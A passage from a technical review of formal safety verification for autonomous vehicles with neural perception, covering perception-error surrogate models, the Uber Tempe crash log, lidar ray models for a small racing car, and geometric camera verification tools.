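| 100% | the whole approach | 1 in 10 |

### Free variation and assumed independence

Ignoring the links between frames is safe in a worst-case model because each step may use any output in M(s), whatever happened before. In the proof by Akinwande and colleagues, light and weather can change freely twenty times a second, although each of their training runs kept them fixed. The proof therefore also covers a drive in constant light.

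However, the proof must also cover runs in which the light changes at every frame to whatever causes the network's worst error. In the ten-frame example, a surrogate that allows a miss in any frame also allows ten in a row, so no proof is possible. The designer would have to limit consecutive misses, for example to nine, and add a miss counter to the state. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that automatically derives such conditions on sequences of network outputs. Someone must then show that the real detector satisfies these conditions.

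In a probabilistic model, a false assumption of independence can make the computed risk far too low, as with the cones and the car of the same colour.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through a realistic case in which a car with a lidar detector that runs ten times a second approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The tracker loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and five more frames without braking can cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses, and an approach lasts at most 55 frames. In uncrowded scenes the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames, which the researchers raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. Treating frames as independent, they calculated a probability of at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for 14 or more misses in an approach.

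If the detector instead missed the same 6.7% of cars in every frame and never missed the others, the probability would be 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times as high. It could be even higher, because a 6.7% miss rate means an average of 3.7 misses in 55 frames, which is compatible with exactly 14 misses in about 26% of approaches and none in the rest. Salay and colleagues consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but they write that one miss of an unusual car probably means the detector will miss it in all later frames too.

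### How long real errors last

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the driving software recorded. The vehicle was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second.

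| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
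| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It discarded the record of her earlier positions each time her label changed, so it could not determine that she was crossing. She was about 22 metres away when it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. The car needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking the software was allowed to use.

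The sensors detected the pedestrian almost the whole time, so a count of missed detections would have shown hardly any error. The system kept mislabeling her because its design made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. At ten frames a second, 5.6 seconds is 56 frames. If each frame had an independent 50% chance of the right label, the chance of 56 wrong labels in a row would be about 1 in 7 × 10¹⁶, so independent errors can't plausibly explain the record. However, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone.

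One crash can't show how common lasting errors are, but tests on recorded drives also suggest that errors can last. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) examines a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second drives. The detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead in 15.25% of test frames. The researchers trained a monitor to predict these misses from the detector's internal signals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.692 for the current frame and 0.687 for the frame 1.5 seconds later.

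If every frame had the same independent chance of a miss, no monitor could score above 0.5. The result could come from the detector repeatedly missing the same object, or from a crowded street, which makes new misses more likely. Yatbaz and colleagues say only that persistent errors may contribute. Either explanation contradicts a model with independent misses at a constant rate.

A camera system that recognises roadworks also made errors that lasted for many frames. In *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), the system switched to its advisory state too early or too late by a median of 39 frames, or 1.3 seconds. The mean was 81 frames, because a few errors were very long. Some of this reflects disagreement about where roadworks begin, but switching early or late still produces consecutive wrong frames.

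### Small error rates over many steps

The proof requires the surrogate model's predicted outputs to include the real perception output at every step, so a single uncovered output is enough to invalidate it. At the same error rate per step, errors that persist across frames make a run less likely to contain an uncovered output than independent errors do, because they are concentrated in fewer runs. If the probability of an uncovered output is at most ε at each of T steps, the union bound limits the probability of at least one to T·ε, however the errors are related.

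In the 238-step braking problem of Akinwande and colleagues, if 0.1% of outputs at each step are uncovered, coverage can fail in up to 23.8% of runs. If the failures are independent, coverage fails in 1 − 0.999²³⁸, or 21.2%, of runs. If they all occur in the same few runs, the figure can be as low as 0.1%. These are probabilities of losing the guarantee, and the probability of a crash may be much lower. To keep the upper bound at 1%, the rate per step must be at most 1 in 23,800.

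Showing that a rate is so low takes a great deal of data. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below α, one needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α) independent samples, or roughly 3/α, even if none contains an error (Patel and Jung, 2026, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*). That is 2,995 samples for a rate of 0.1% and about 71,000 for a rate of 1 in 23,800.

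Frames from the same drive aren't independent samples, because neighbouring frames show the same objects from nearly the same position. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames from only 150 drives. Patel and Jung ran 240 tests of whether a limit on false detections that was met in one condition still held in another, for example after a change from clear weather to rain. 168 of the tests gave a definite answer when they treated frames as independent, but only five did when they treated whole drives as the independent units.

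### Average accuracy

An average can hide the errors that matter. Suppose the network in the braking example is exact except between 20 and 30 metres, where it overestimates by 10%. Its error averaged evenly over distances from 0 to 100 metres is only 1%, but the car still brakes at 22.7 metres and hits the obstacle at 6 metres per second.

The same applies to averages over time. Piazzoni and colleagues had Apollo follow another car to a red light while their error model hid that car at random intervals. Raising the detection frequency above about 75% did not reduce collisions. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more, and Apollo could avoid a collision even at a low detection frequency if the gaps were short.

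Averaging over a region of the state space can also make a proven safety bound wrong. Cleaveland and colleagues assigned each stretch of road its average detection probability, with a margin for sampling error. The model's range for the safety probability contained the true value only when the stretches were short.

### When errors change what the camera sees

In a closed loop, a perception error also affects the images that follow. If a lane-keeping car's position estimate is wrong, the car steers off course, and its camera then captures the lane from an angle that is rare in the recordings. The next estimate may be worse and take the car further off course.

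As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 238 steps in a run has a 0.1% chance of an error. If the car recovers at once, it averages 0.24 steps in error per run. If it stays among unfamiliar views until the run ends, the average can reach 0.001·(238 + 237 + … + 1), or about 28 steps. Without recovery, this average grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

In the transfer argument, Rₜ already contains every state that the permitted errors can lead to. The difficulty is showing coverage, because the evidence has to include states that a well-driven car avoids. Akinwande and colleagues collected their training images from runs in which the controller received the true state. If a wrong estimate makes a car brake late, it comes closer to the obstacle at a higher speed than the recorded car did from the same starting point. Changing the controller also changes Rₜ, so a surrogate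 that was adequate for the old controller needs a new check.

Cleaveland and colleagues collected their perception data in simulated runs at a constant 6 metres per second. They then tested the braking system from 20 metres per second with the obstacle 50 metres away, and 330 of 500 runs ended in a crash. A simpler model built from the same data, without confidence intervals, never gave a range that contained the true safety probability. The experiment doesn't show how much the change of speed contributed to this error, because the simpler model also ignored sampling error and variation within each stretch of road. The ranges from their full method contained the true value, but they were wide.

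### The cost of allowing too much

A designer can guard against all these errors by making M(s) larger, but this makes the controller more conservative. If M(d) in the braking example allows errors of 10% in either direction, the controller must brake when the estimated distance is 27.5 metres to be sure of starting by a true distance of 25 metres. When the network underestimates by 10%, the car then brakes at 30.6 metres. If M(d) allows errors of 50%, the threshold rises to 37.5 metres. Even if the network is exact, the car then always brakes 12.5 metres earlier than necessary. Mitra and colleagues note that a single error bound for all situations works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary.

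Unnecessary braking is a hazard, and designers who try to avoid it may introduce another. Uber's software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. In the Tempe crash, this one-second delay began 1.2 seconds before impact.

Reducing one kind of error can increase another. Patel and Jung used thresholds to reject uncertain detections. In their frame-based tests, the thresholds that still kept false detections below 1% after conditions changed accepted at most 29% of correct detections. A surrogate that modeled only false detections would make such a detector look excellent, even though it rejects most of the cars it correctly detects.

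Conservatism also makes a failed proof hard to interpret. The vehicle may be unsafe, the surrogate may allow errors that never happen, or the verifier's own over-approximation may be too coarse. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting states of the braking problem into 10,000 cells. An earlier verifier had left 3,868 of them undecided. With the same surrogate and a more precise analysis, which took about 1,030 hours of GPU time, they proved all but one of these safe. The earlier verifier's coarseness had therefore caused nearly all the undecided results.

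## How well does a geometric model of lidar predict what a real car does?

Researchers who use a surrogate to prove a vehicle safe seldom go on to drive it, but Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) did in *Case Study*. They modeled the lidar of a small racing car geometrically, tried to prove that neural network controllers for the car were safe, and then drove it with twelve of those controllers. In the published version (2020), they completed more of the proofs and changed one driving result.

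The car is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. It is also called F1TENTH and RoboRacer, as in the survey *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (2025). In this study it drives through 1.5-metre-wide hallways that meet at right angles. The throttle is constant, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, and the controller only steers. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers that turns a lidar scan directly into a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees ten times a second. The geometric model replaces only the lidar, so it is a sensor surrogate.

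The researchers trained the controllers in simulation by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for staying off the walls and penalising heavy steering, since smooth controllers are easier to verify. They aimed to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take a right turn and get halfway down the next hallway. At full steering, the modelled car turns in a circle with a radius of about 1.7 metres, which leaves little room to correct a late turn.

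### The length of a ray

Suppose the lidar is a distance d from a straight wall, measured at right angles to it, and a ray leaves at an angle φ from that perpendicular. The ray, the perpendicular and the wall form a right-angled triangle with the ray as its longest side. If r is the length of the ray, then cos φ = d/r, so

r = d / cos φ

The car's position determines its distance to each wall. A ray's direction, β = θ + α, is the car's heading θ plus the ray's fixed angle α on the lidar. A ray with β = 0 points straight at the wall ahead, and positive angles are to the left. In a right turn, up to four walls are in view, and the wall the ray hits depends on how β compares with θ_l and θ_r, the directions of the left and right corners.

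| Direction of the ray | Wall it meets | Length of the ray |
|---|---|---|
| β ≤ θ_r | Right wall of the first hallway | d_right / cos(90° + β) |
| θ_r < β ≤ −90° | Near wall of the next hallway | d_near / cos(180° + β) |
| −90° < β ≤ θ_l | Wall ahead | d_ahead / cos β |
| β > θ_l | Left wall of the first hallway | d_left / cos(90° − β) |

If no wall lies within 5 metres, the model returns 5 metres. The researchers chose this limit because their lidar was unreliable at longer distances.

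The formulas contain no noise and no information about what the walls are made of. For each state the model allows exactly one scan.

### Why a few dozen rays are already hard

The length of a ray that runs almost parallel to a wall is very sensitive to the car's heading. If the car is 0.75 metres from the wall, a ray at 80 degrees from the perpendicular is 4.32 metres long, and a ray at 81 degrees is 4.79 metres long. One degree of uncertainty about the heading therefore becomes 47 centimetres of uncertainty in the network's input. The same one-degree change alters the length of a ray that meets the wall head-on by about a tenth of a millimetre.

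Near a corner, a reachable set may contain some states in which a ray meets the left wall and others in which it meets the wall ahead. No single row of the table describes the ray for all these states, so the verifier has to split the set and follow each part separately. Each part can split again at another ray or a later step. If every part split in two at each of ten steps, there would be 1,024 parts. More rays create more chances of a split, and Ivanov and colleagues describe the number of parts as growing exponentially with the number of rays.

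To limit both effects, they cut the 20-centimetre starting range into 0.5-centimetre pieces and ran a separate proof for each. If a proof failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. They used Verisig, the only tool at the time in which they could express the ray model. Verisig rewrites the network as a system of differential equations and combines it with the models of the car and the lidar. The network took only about 10% of the computing time, and most of the rest went into the motion of the car and the ray model.

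The lidar produces 1,081 rays per scan, and the proofs used a small fraction of them. In the 2019 version, Verisig verified seven of twelve controllers with 21 rays, taking on average between one and two and a half hours for each piece of the starting range. With 41 rays, it verified the smaller of two networks on 98 of the 100 pieces. The researchers stopped the other two after 24 hours, which left 0.4 centimetres of the starting range unverified. Verisig finished neither network with 61 rays. The study's limit of "around 40" rays is less than 4% of a scan.

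Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) extended the proofs for this car in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*. They proved that it is safe in simulation on any track made from five kinds of segment: a straight, two left turns and two right turns. For each kind, they defined an entry region and an exit region. They proved that a car starting in the entry region reaches the exit region without crashing, and that every exit region lies within the entry region of whatever segment comes next. By induction, the car can drive any sequence of segments safely. A second network predicts which kind of segment the car is in, and the proof allows for wrong predictions.

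Each turn required 1,000 proofs, which took 6 to 12 hours each on average. Some split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. The researchers computed an entry region 8 centimetres wide, in which the car's heading may vary by only about a third of a degree in total. They enlarged it slightly for the proofs, but a real car would still have to end every segment within very tight limits on position and heading.

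The number of lidar rays in studies of this car has not grown much. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) still used 21. Its proof avoids the ray formulas by replacing the lidar and the network with measured error probabilities.

### Driving the controllers

Ivanov and colleagues then built a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. They tested each of the twelve 21-ray controllers in ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered (the masked hallway) and ten with nothing covered (the original hallway). A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3-metre margin in the proof.

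In the table, DDPG and TD3 are the two training algorithms, and 64 and 128 are the numbers of neurons in each hidden layer.

| Controller | Proof in 2019 | Proof in 2020 | Safe runs of 10, masked | Safe runs of 10, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 64, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | Unfinished | Unfinished | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | Unfinished | Yes | 10 | 8 |
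| DDPG 128, no. 2 | Unfinished | Yes | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | Unfinished | Unfinished | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 64, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 64, no. 3 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9 (5 in the 2020 version) |
| TD3 128, no. 3 | Tool crashed | Yes | 9 | 9 |

In the masked hallway, 109 of 120 runs were safe. In the original hallway, 76 of 120 were safe by the 2019 figures and 72 by the 2020 figures, because of the one changed result. Two controllers with a completed proof in 2019, the first two in the table, were safe in only 2 of 20 runs there, while the other five verified controllers were safe in 45 of 50 (41 by the 2020 figures). With only ten runs per controller, nine safe runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to over 99%. But chance can't explain the difference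 between 2 of 20 and 45 of 50.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the masked hallway that "the verification result is strongly correlated with safe performance". The table only weakly supports this. The controllers verified in the 2019 proofs were safe in 64 of 70 masked runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%), so the verified controllers were not noticeably safer. Cars with either kind of controller usually drove safely when the hallway resembled the model. However, the verified controllers still crashed in six runs, which their proofs rule out, so the real system must have departed from the model in those runs.

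### Rays that vanish

The researchers attribute the crashes to lidar faults, some of which remained in the masked hallway. A matt wall scatters the laser pulse in all directions, so some of the light returns to the lidar, but a shiny surface can reflect the pulse away like a mirror. The lidar then receives no echo from the wall and outputs a distance that is far too long, as it would for open space. A network that has learned to steer towards open space may steer into the wall.

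The ray model has no scans with missing returns, so it does not cover the real run and the proof no longer applies to it. Rays that do return are much closer to the model. In the 2020 version, the researchers compared scans from a stationary car with the formulas and found that over 90% of these rays were within 5 centimetres of the prediction. They attributed the larger errors to imprecise measurement of the car's heading, which would fit the sensitivity of near-parallel rays to heading. The model allows only one scan per state, so strictly even a 5-centimetre error lies outside it, although the verifier's over-approximation may absorb small errors.

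The researchers also reproduced the crashes in simulation. When they removed five random rays around the turn, the four controllers they tested were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. The same controllers had been safe in 0%, 40%, 90% and 90% of real runs in the original hallway. The missing rays explain much of the difference between controllers. However, the researchers could not train a controller that handled missing rays. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) later used the simulated car, with three or five rays missing, to test run-time monitors.

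### What an unfinished proof means

Five controllers had no proof in 2019. For four of them, Verisig was still running after ten hours on pieces of 0.1 centimetres, and for the fifth the software crashed. Verisig found no run that violated the property for any of the five. The lack of a proof may be due to the over-approximation rather than the controller, or the computation may have needed more time. Three of the five had a completed proof a year later. Of the two still without a proof, one was safe in 18 of its 20 real runs and the other in 9.

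The difficulty of a proof can still be informative. If a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input, the reachable set grows quickly and the verifier needs smaller pieces. Ivanov and colleagues therefore suggest that needing small pieces is a sign of a less robust controller. In 2019 this matched the driving results exactly. The two verified controllers that failed in the original hallway had needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres, while the five that did well had needed pieces of 0.5 centimetres. In 2020 it did not match. DDPG 64, no. 2, was verified with pieces of 0.5 centimetres, though it had been safe in only two of ten runs, while DDPG 128, no. 1, needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres and had been safe in eight.

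### An ideal model plus learned noise

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Waite, Robey and colleagues used the recordings from these drives to try to correct the ray model. They kept the formulas as an ideal model and added a noise model, which changes the ideal scan into one that the real lidar might produce. The proof covers both models together. This approach takes less data than learning a model of the whole lidar, and engineers can combine the same ideal model with different noise models for different buildings.

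They distinguish two kinds of noise. Let Δ_x be the difference between the real and the ideal measurement in state x.

- Benign noise changes slowly from state to state. Formally, for every ε_x there is an ε_Δ such that if two states differ by at most ε_x, their noise differs by at most ε_Δ. It can be large, as when dim light darkens every image by the same amount.
- Adversarial noise changes abruptly. Formally, there is a set of states X_a whose noise differs from the noise in every state x by more than some ε_a > 0. No attacker needs to be involved. A ray that vanishes at one angle and returns at a slightly different one is adversarial in this sense.

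The formal definitions are looser than the idea behind them. Lidar readings lie between 0 and 5 metres, so all lidar noise is benign under the first definition if ε_Δ = 5. The second definition can hold only if x ranges over states outside X_a, because the noise in a state doesn't differ from itself. The practical distinction is whether a small continuous network can learn the noise.

Vanishing rays are hard for such a network to model because a continuous function that goes from 1 metre to 5 metres has to pass through every value in between, including many that the lidar never produces. The verifier would have to account for all of these values. Waite and colleagues therefore trained a classifier that predicts which of the 21 rays vanish, given the car's position, heading and ideal scan. The model sets those rays to 5 metres and keeps the ideal length for the rest.

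The training data came from 115 real trajectories. The recordings contained scans but not the car's true position, so the researchers estimated the position using the ideal lidar model and the model of the car's motion. They then marked a ray as vanished if its real length differed from the ideal length by more than a threshold. Errors in the estimated position could produce wrong labels, particularly for near-parallel rays.

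They also trained a second network, a denoiser, which restores a scan with missing rays to an approximately ideal one before it reaches the controller. With the denoiser in place, they proved that one controller, TD3 64, no. 2, takes the right turn safely from anywhere in a 20-centimetre starting range. The proof had 8,236 pieces, which took an average of three hours each, or roughly 24,600 hours of computing time in total. Each piece split into almost seven branches on average, partly because the classifier's output for a ray could be uncertain within a reachable set.

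### Judging the model by its effect on steering

Comparing a noise model's scans with real ones ray by ray can be a misleading way to check the model. If the model removes the ray next to the one that really vanished, two readings are wrong by metres, yet the steering command may be almost the same. In another scan, a single wrong ray may change the command completely.

Waite and colleagues therefore feed both scans to the controller and compare the steering angles. Their control-based measure is the average of

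|h(real scan) − h(modelled scan)|

over the recorded data, where h is the controller. They also simulate whole drives and compare the share of safe runs with the share in reality. For systems that estimate their state before choosing a command, they compare the estimates instead.

Steering is the right quantity to compare, because coverage for a sensor surrogate depends on the network's output rather than the scan. But a proof needs the largest error, not the average. The result applies only to the controller used in the comparison, so a retrained controller needs a new comparison even if the lidar and the hallway stay the same.

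On average, the steering commands on modelled scans were close to those on real scans, and much closer than with the ideal model alone. But on some scans the error was 30 degrees, the full range from hard left to hard right. The classifier in the proof labelled all 21 rays correctly in only 87% of scans. These results are on the training data, because the researchers had only 115 trajectories and used them all for training.

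The simulated drives are a somewhat more independent test, because the car can leave the recorded paths. For most controllers, the predicted share of safe runs was close to the real share. The ranges below cover five classifiers of different sizes, and none of these simulations used the denoiser.

| Controller | Safe runs in reality | Safe runs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | 80% | 82–97% |
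| TD3 64, no. 2 | 90% | 74–92% |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 90% | 78–98% |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | 0% | 27–32% |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 40% | 84–89% |

The last two predictions are too optimistic. If DDPG 128, no. 3, were really safe in 29% of runs, the chance of ten unsafe runs in a row would be about 3%, so bad luck could barely explain the result. Bad luck can't plausibly explain the other case, because with a true rate of 84%, the chance of four or fewer safe runs out of ten is about 1 in 500.

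A larger classifier did not solve the problem. The largest one labelled every training scan correctly but still predicted 27% and 88% for these two controllers. The problem must have another cause, perhaps scans from places where no recorded car had been, or the model of the car's motion.

The noise model is not good enough to support a safety claim about the real car, though Waite and colleagues consider it good enough for a meaningful proof. The classifier gives a single pattern of missing rays for each position, learned from one hallway, so moving a metal cabinet could invalidate it. The researchers also did not drive the car with the denoiser, and they list an experiment on a real platform as future work. They write that all twelve original controllers had been verified, but both versions of the earlier study list two of them, DDPG 64, no. 3, and DDPG 128, no. 3, as unfinished.

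### Other ways to model the missing rays

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) compared three lidar models for the same car. The first was the ideal ray model with a little random noise. The second also removed five random rays for the whole of each run. The third was a generative adversarial network (a neural network that learns to produce realistic data) trained on the real scans.

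Researchers fed simulated and recorded lidar scans to six new controllers and measured how far the distribution of steering commands from one set of scans would have to shift to match the distribution from the other. They compared only the straight part of the hallway because the recordings did not include the car's true positions.

| Lidar model | Distance from commands on real scans, across six controllers |
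|---|---|
| Ideal, with noise | 2.0 to 7.6 |
| Five random rays missing | 2.0 to 7.9 |
| Generative network | 0.9 to 2.4 |

Removing rays at random brought the commands closer to the real ones for three controllers and moved them further away for the other three. On this measure, where rays vanish seems to matter as much as whether they do. The generative network came closest for every controller, but for one of them the distribution of commands still differed clearly from the real one.

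The choice of model also changed whether the controllers appeared safe. Cleaveland and colleagues simulated 50,000 runs for each controller with each model. All six controllers kept the required distance from the walls in at least 90% of runs with the ideal model, but none did with either of the other two. The controller with the largest margin in the ideal model had the worst result with the generative network, and the controller with the best result with that network ranked fifth out of six in the ideal model. Engineers who choose a controller by its performance in the ideal model may therefore pick one that performs badly when there are reflections. These results are statistical estimates from simulation, not proofs about every run.

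All the recordings came from an indoor hallway, so none of these models has learned the effects of rain or fog. Even with suitable data, the classifier by Waite and colleagues could not represent an echo from a raindrop, because the echo makes a reading too short and the classifier can only lengthen a ray to 5 metres. It also can't represent multipath, in which a pulse bounces off a shiny wall, hits something else and returns by a longer route, because the resulting false distance can be anywhere between the true one and the maximum.

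### Proofs that leave out the walls

Another option is to state the safety property in terms of the lidar readings, which requires no model of the scene. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) did this in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* for an indoor robot whose lidar has 11 rays. A large network interprets the camera image and a plain-language instruction, then passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network also receives the lidar readings and chooses the action. The property forbids actions such as driving forward when the readings show an obstacle close ahead, whatever numbers the large network supplies.

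Because the verifier works on ranges of readings directly, it needs neither the cosine formula nor the case distinctions at corners. It identifies the inputs for which the small network is safe, with a statistical guarantee that at most a small fraction of those inputs lead to violations. For the remaining inputs, a separate program checks each action while the robot is driving and replaces it if it is unsafe. The network and this program together had no safety violations in simulation, and the researchers transferred them to a physical robot without retraining.

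This removes the ray model from the proof, but vanished rays are still a problem. If a wall is 0.3 metres away and the lidar returns its maximum of 3 metres, the property allows the car to drive forward. The property also covers only one decision at a time, so proving it does not by itself show that a whole drive is safe.

*Case Study* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small wheeled robot whose localisation software compares the lidar scan with a map and passes the robot's position and heading to the controller. The verifier then works with three numbers instead of a scan, and is fast enough to recompute the reachable set over a short horizon every 0.2 seconds during the drive. The analysis makes no allowance for errors in the localisation software, which would shift the whole reachable set.

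## Can the camera and the scene be modelled by geometry?

A geometric camera model computes an image from the position of the camera and the positions and colours of the objects around it. Like the ray formulas for lidar, it is a sensor surrogate, so the proof still covers the real network. Computing the image for one camera position is routine in computer graphics, but a proof needs the images from every position in a region, which are much harder to compute.

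### From a point to a pixel

The usual model is the pinhole camera, in which all light enters through a single point. Suppose a point in the scene lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres above it and Z metres ahead. The model computes the point's pixel in two steps.

1. Project the point onto the image plane, which lies at a distance f (the focal length) from the pinhole. By similar triangles, x = f·X/Z and y = f·Y/Z.
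2. Divide x by the width of a pixel and y by its height, and round both down. The results are the column and the row, counted from the centre of the image.

The drone in two of the studies below has a camera with a focal length of 35 millimetres and only 49×49 pixels, each 0.512 millimetres wide and 0.381 high. If the corner of a white box is 1 metre to the right, 0.5 metres up and 10 metres ahead, then x = 35·1/10 = 3.5 millimetres and y = 35·0.5/10 = 1.75 millimetres. Since 3.5/0.512 = 6.84 and 1.75/0.381 = 4.59, the corner falls in column 6 and row 4.

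At 10 metres, one pixel of this camera covers a strip 14.6 centimetres wide. The corner is close to the boundary of its pixel, so it falls in column 7 if the drone moves 2.4 centimetres to the left. If a vertical edge one metre long runs down from the corner, a column of about ten pixels changes colour at the same moment. A one-degree turn has a larger effect, shifting everything at 10 metres by 17.5 centimetres, which is more than a pixel.

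Every corner in the scene has its own thresholds. Suppose that 500 corners lie about 10 metres away and that the drone may be anywhere in a vertical square with sides of 1 centimetre. On average, 34 corners change pixel column as the drone moves across the square, and 46 change pixel row as it moves from bottom to top. These thresholds divide the square into 35 × 47, or about 1,600, small rectangles, each of which can have a different image. For a camera with a focal length of 8 millimetres and 640×480 pixels, each 0.015 millimetres wide, the number of rectangles is about 72,000. The set of possible images is therefore a long list of separate cases that no short formula describes.

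### Regions with identical images

The image, and therefore the network's output, stays the same between two thresholds. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) bases a proof method on this. It describes the scene as a set of coloured triangles. The renderer moves each corner of a triangle to the corner of the pixel it falls in, then colours the triangle, so the image depends only on which pixels the corners fall in. Where triangles overlap, the nearest one determines the colour.

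A corner at sideways position x₀ and distance Z stays in column a as long as the camera's sideways position x_c satisfies

x₀ − (a + 1)·w·Z/f < x_c ≤ x₀ − a·w·Z/f

where w is the width of a pixel. For the corner of the box, x_c can range from −2.4 to 12.3 centimetres. The overlap of all such ranges, for every corner and both directions, is a region in which the camera captures identical images.

AirVerif picks a position in the starting region, computes the surrounding region in which the camera produces the same image, removes that region and repeats until it has covered the whole starting region. It runs the network once per region, moves the region according to the output and splits it again in the same way. The network can be of any type because AirVerif runs it without analysing it. AirVerif reports "safe" if and only if every run in the modelled scene reaches the target without a collision.

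However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. A second version of the algorithm merges regions that lead to the same command, and examines them separately only if the merged region hits an obstacle. In the experiments, a drone followed a road for about 10 metres, starting anywhere in a 1-centimetre cube. The first version reached its 30-minute limit on every safe scene with 66 or more edges. The second proved a scene with 636 edges safe in 28 minutes. In a scene with 786 edges, the solver could not list all the images for the whole cube, so the researchers proved safety for a quarter of it.

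Searching by regions also helps find rare collisions. In seven scenes, 30 minutes of simulation from random starting points found no collisions, while a search over regions in which the camera image stays the same found between 1 and 12 in each scene.

The method depends on the renderer moving corners to pixel boundaries, which no real camera does. A real pixel averages the light over its area, so its brightness changes gradually as an edge crosses it. With 256 brightness levels, the value of a pixel on a black-and-white edge 10 metres away would change with every 0.6 millimetres of sideways movement, so regions with identical images would be tiny even without sensor noise.

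### A range for every pixel

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list of images with a single interval image. It gives each pixel a range of red, green and blue values that includes every colour the pixel can have from anywhere in the region.

To compute the interval image, their tool, CamVerif, works out which colours and distances each triangle can contribute to each pixel. It then drops a triangle from a pixel if another triangle is certain to be in front of it. If a red triangle always covers a pixel at 10 to 10.5 metres and a green one is at least 20 metres away, the pixel must be red. At another pixel, the red triangle may be present from only some positions, so the range must also include green and the background colour. The researchers prove that the interval image contains every image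 the model can produce from the region.

The interval image also contains images that the model cannot produce. When the edge of the box moves to another column, ten pixels change together, so there are two possible images. The interval image allows each of these pixels to change separately, which gives at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

A network verifier then determines which commands (left, straight or right) the network can give for the interval image, and CamVerif follows each one. If a path hits an obstacle, the tool traces the collision back and splits the region. As a last resort, it uses identical-image regions, so a verdict of "unsafe" is also exact for the model.

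The last column of the table gives the number of commands that the interval images ruled out, out of three for every region examined.

| Scene | Edges | Distance | AirVerif | CamVerif | Commands ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple road | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 24 of 36 |
| Road with obstacles | 636 | 10.5 m | 28 minutes | 4.8 hours | 121 of 435 |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | No result | 48 minutes | 23 of 36 |
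| Warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | No result | 36 hours | 81 of 654 |
| London, first scene | 68,400 | 10.5 m | No result | 82 hours | 0 of 1,209 |
| London, second scene | 95,850 | 10.5 m | No result | 76 hours | 5 of 1,191 |
| Street | 7,779 | 25.5 m | No result | Undecided after 20 hours | 221 of 1,650 |

The scenes are much larger, but the London results provide little evidence about the network. In the first London scene, the interval images never ruled out a command, so CamVerif checked all three commands at every step. It still found no collision, which shows that no obstacle was within reach. A network that chose commands at random would have passed the same proof. In the warehouse, where a robot follows a yellow line, the interval images ruled out about one command in eight.

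The distances are also short. CamVerif ran for 20 hours on each of five problems with a distance of 25.5 metres without proving any of them safe or unsafe, although Habeeb and colleagues expect it would prove them safe with more time. A car at 10 metres per second covers that distance in about two and a half seconds. Most starting regions were again 1-centimetre cubes, and covering one square metre at a fixed camera height takes 10,000 of them.

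### Putting the camera into the network

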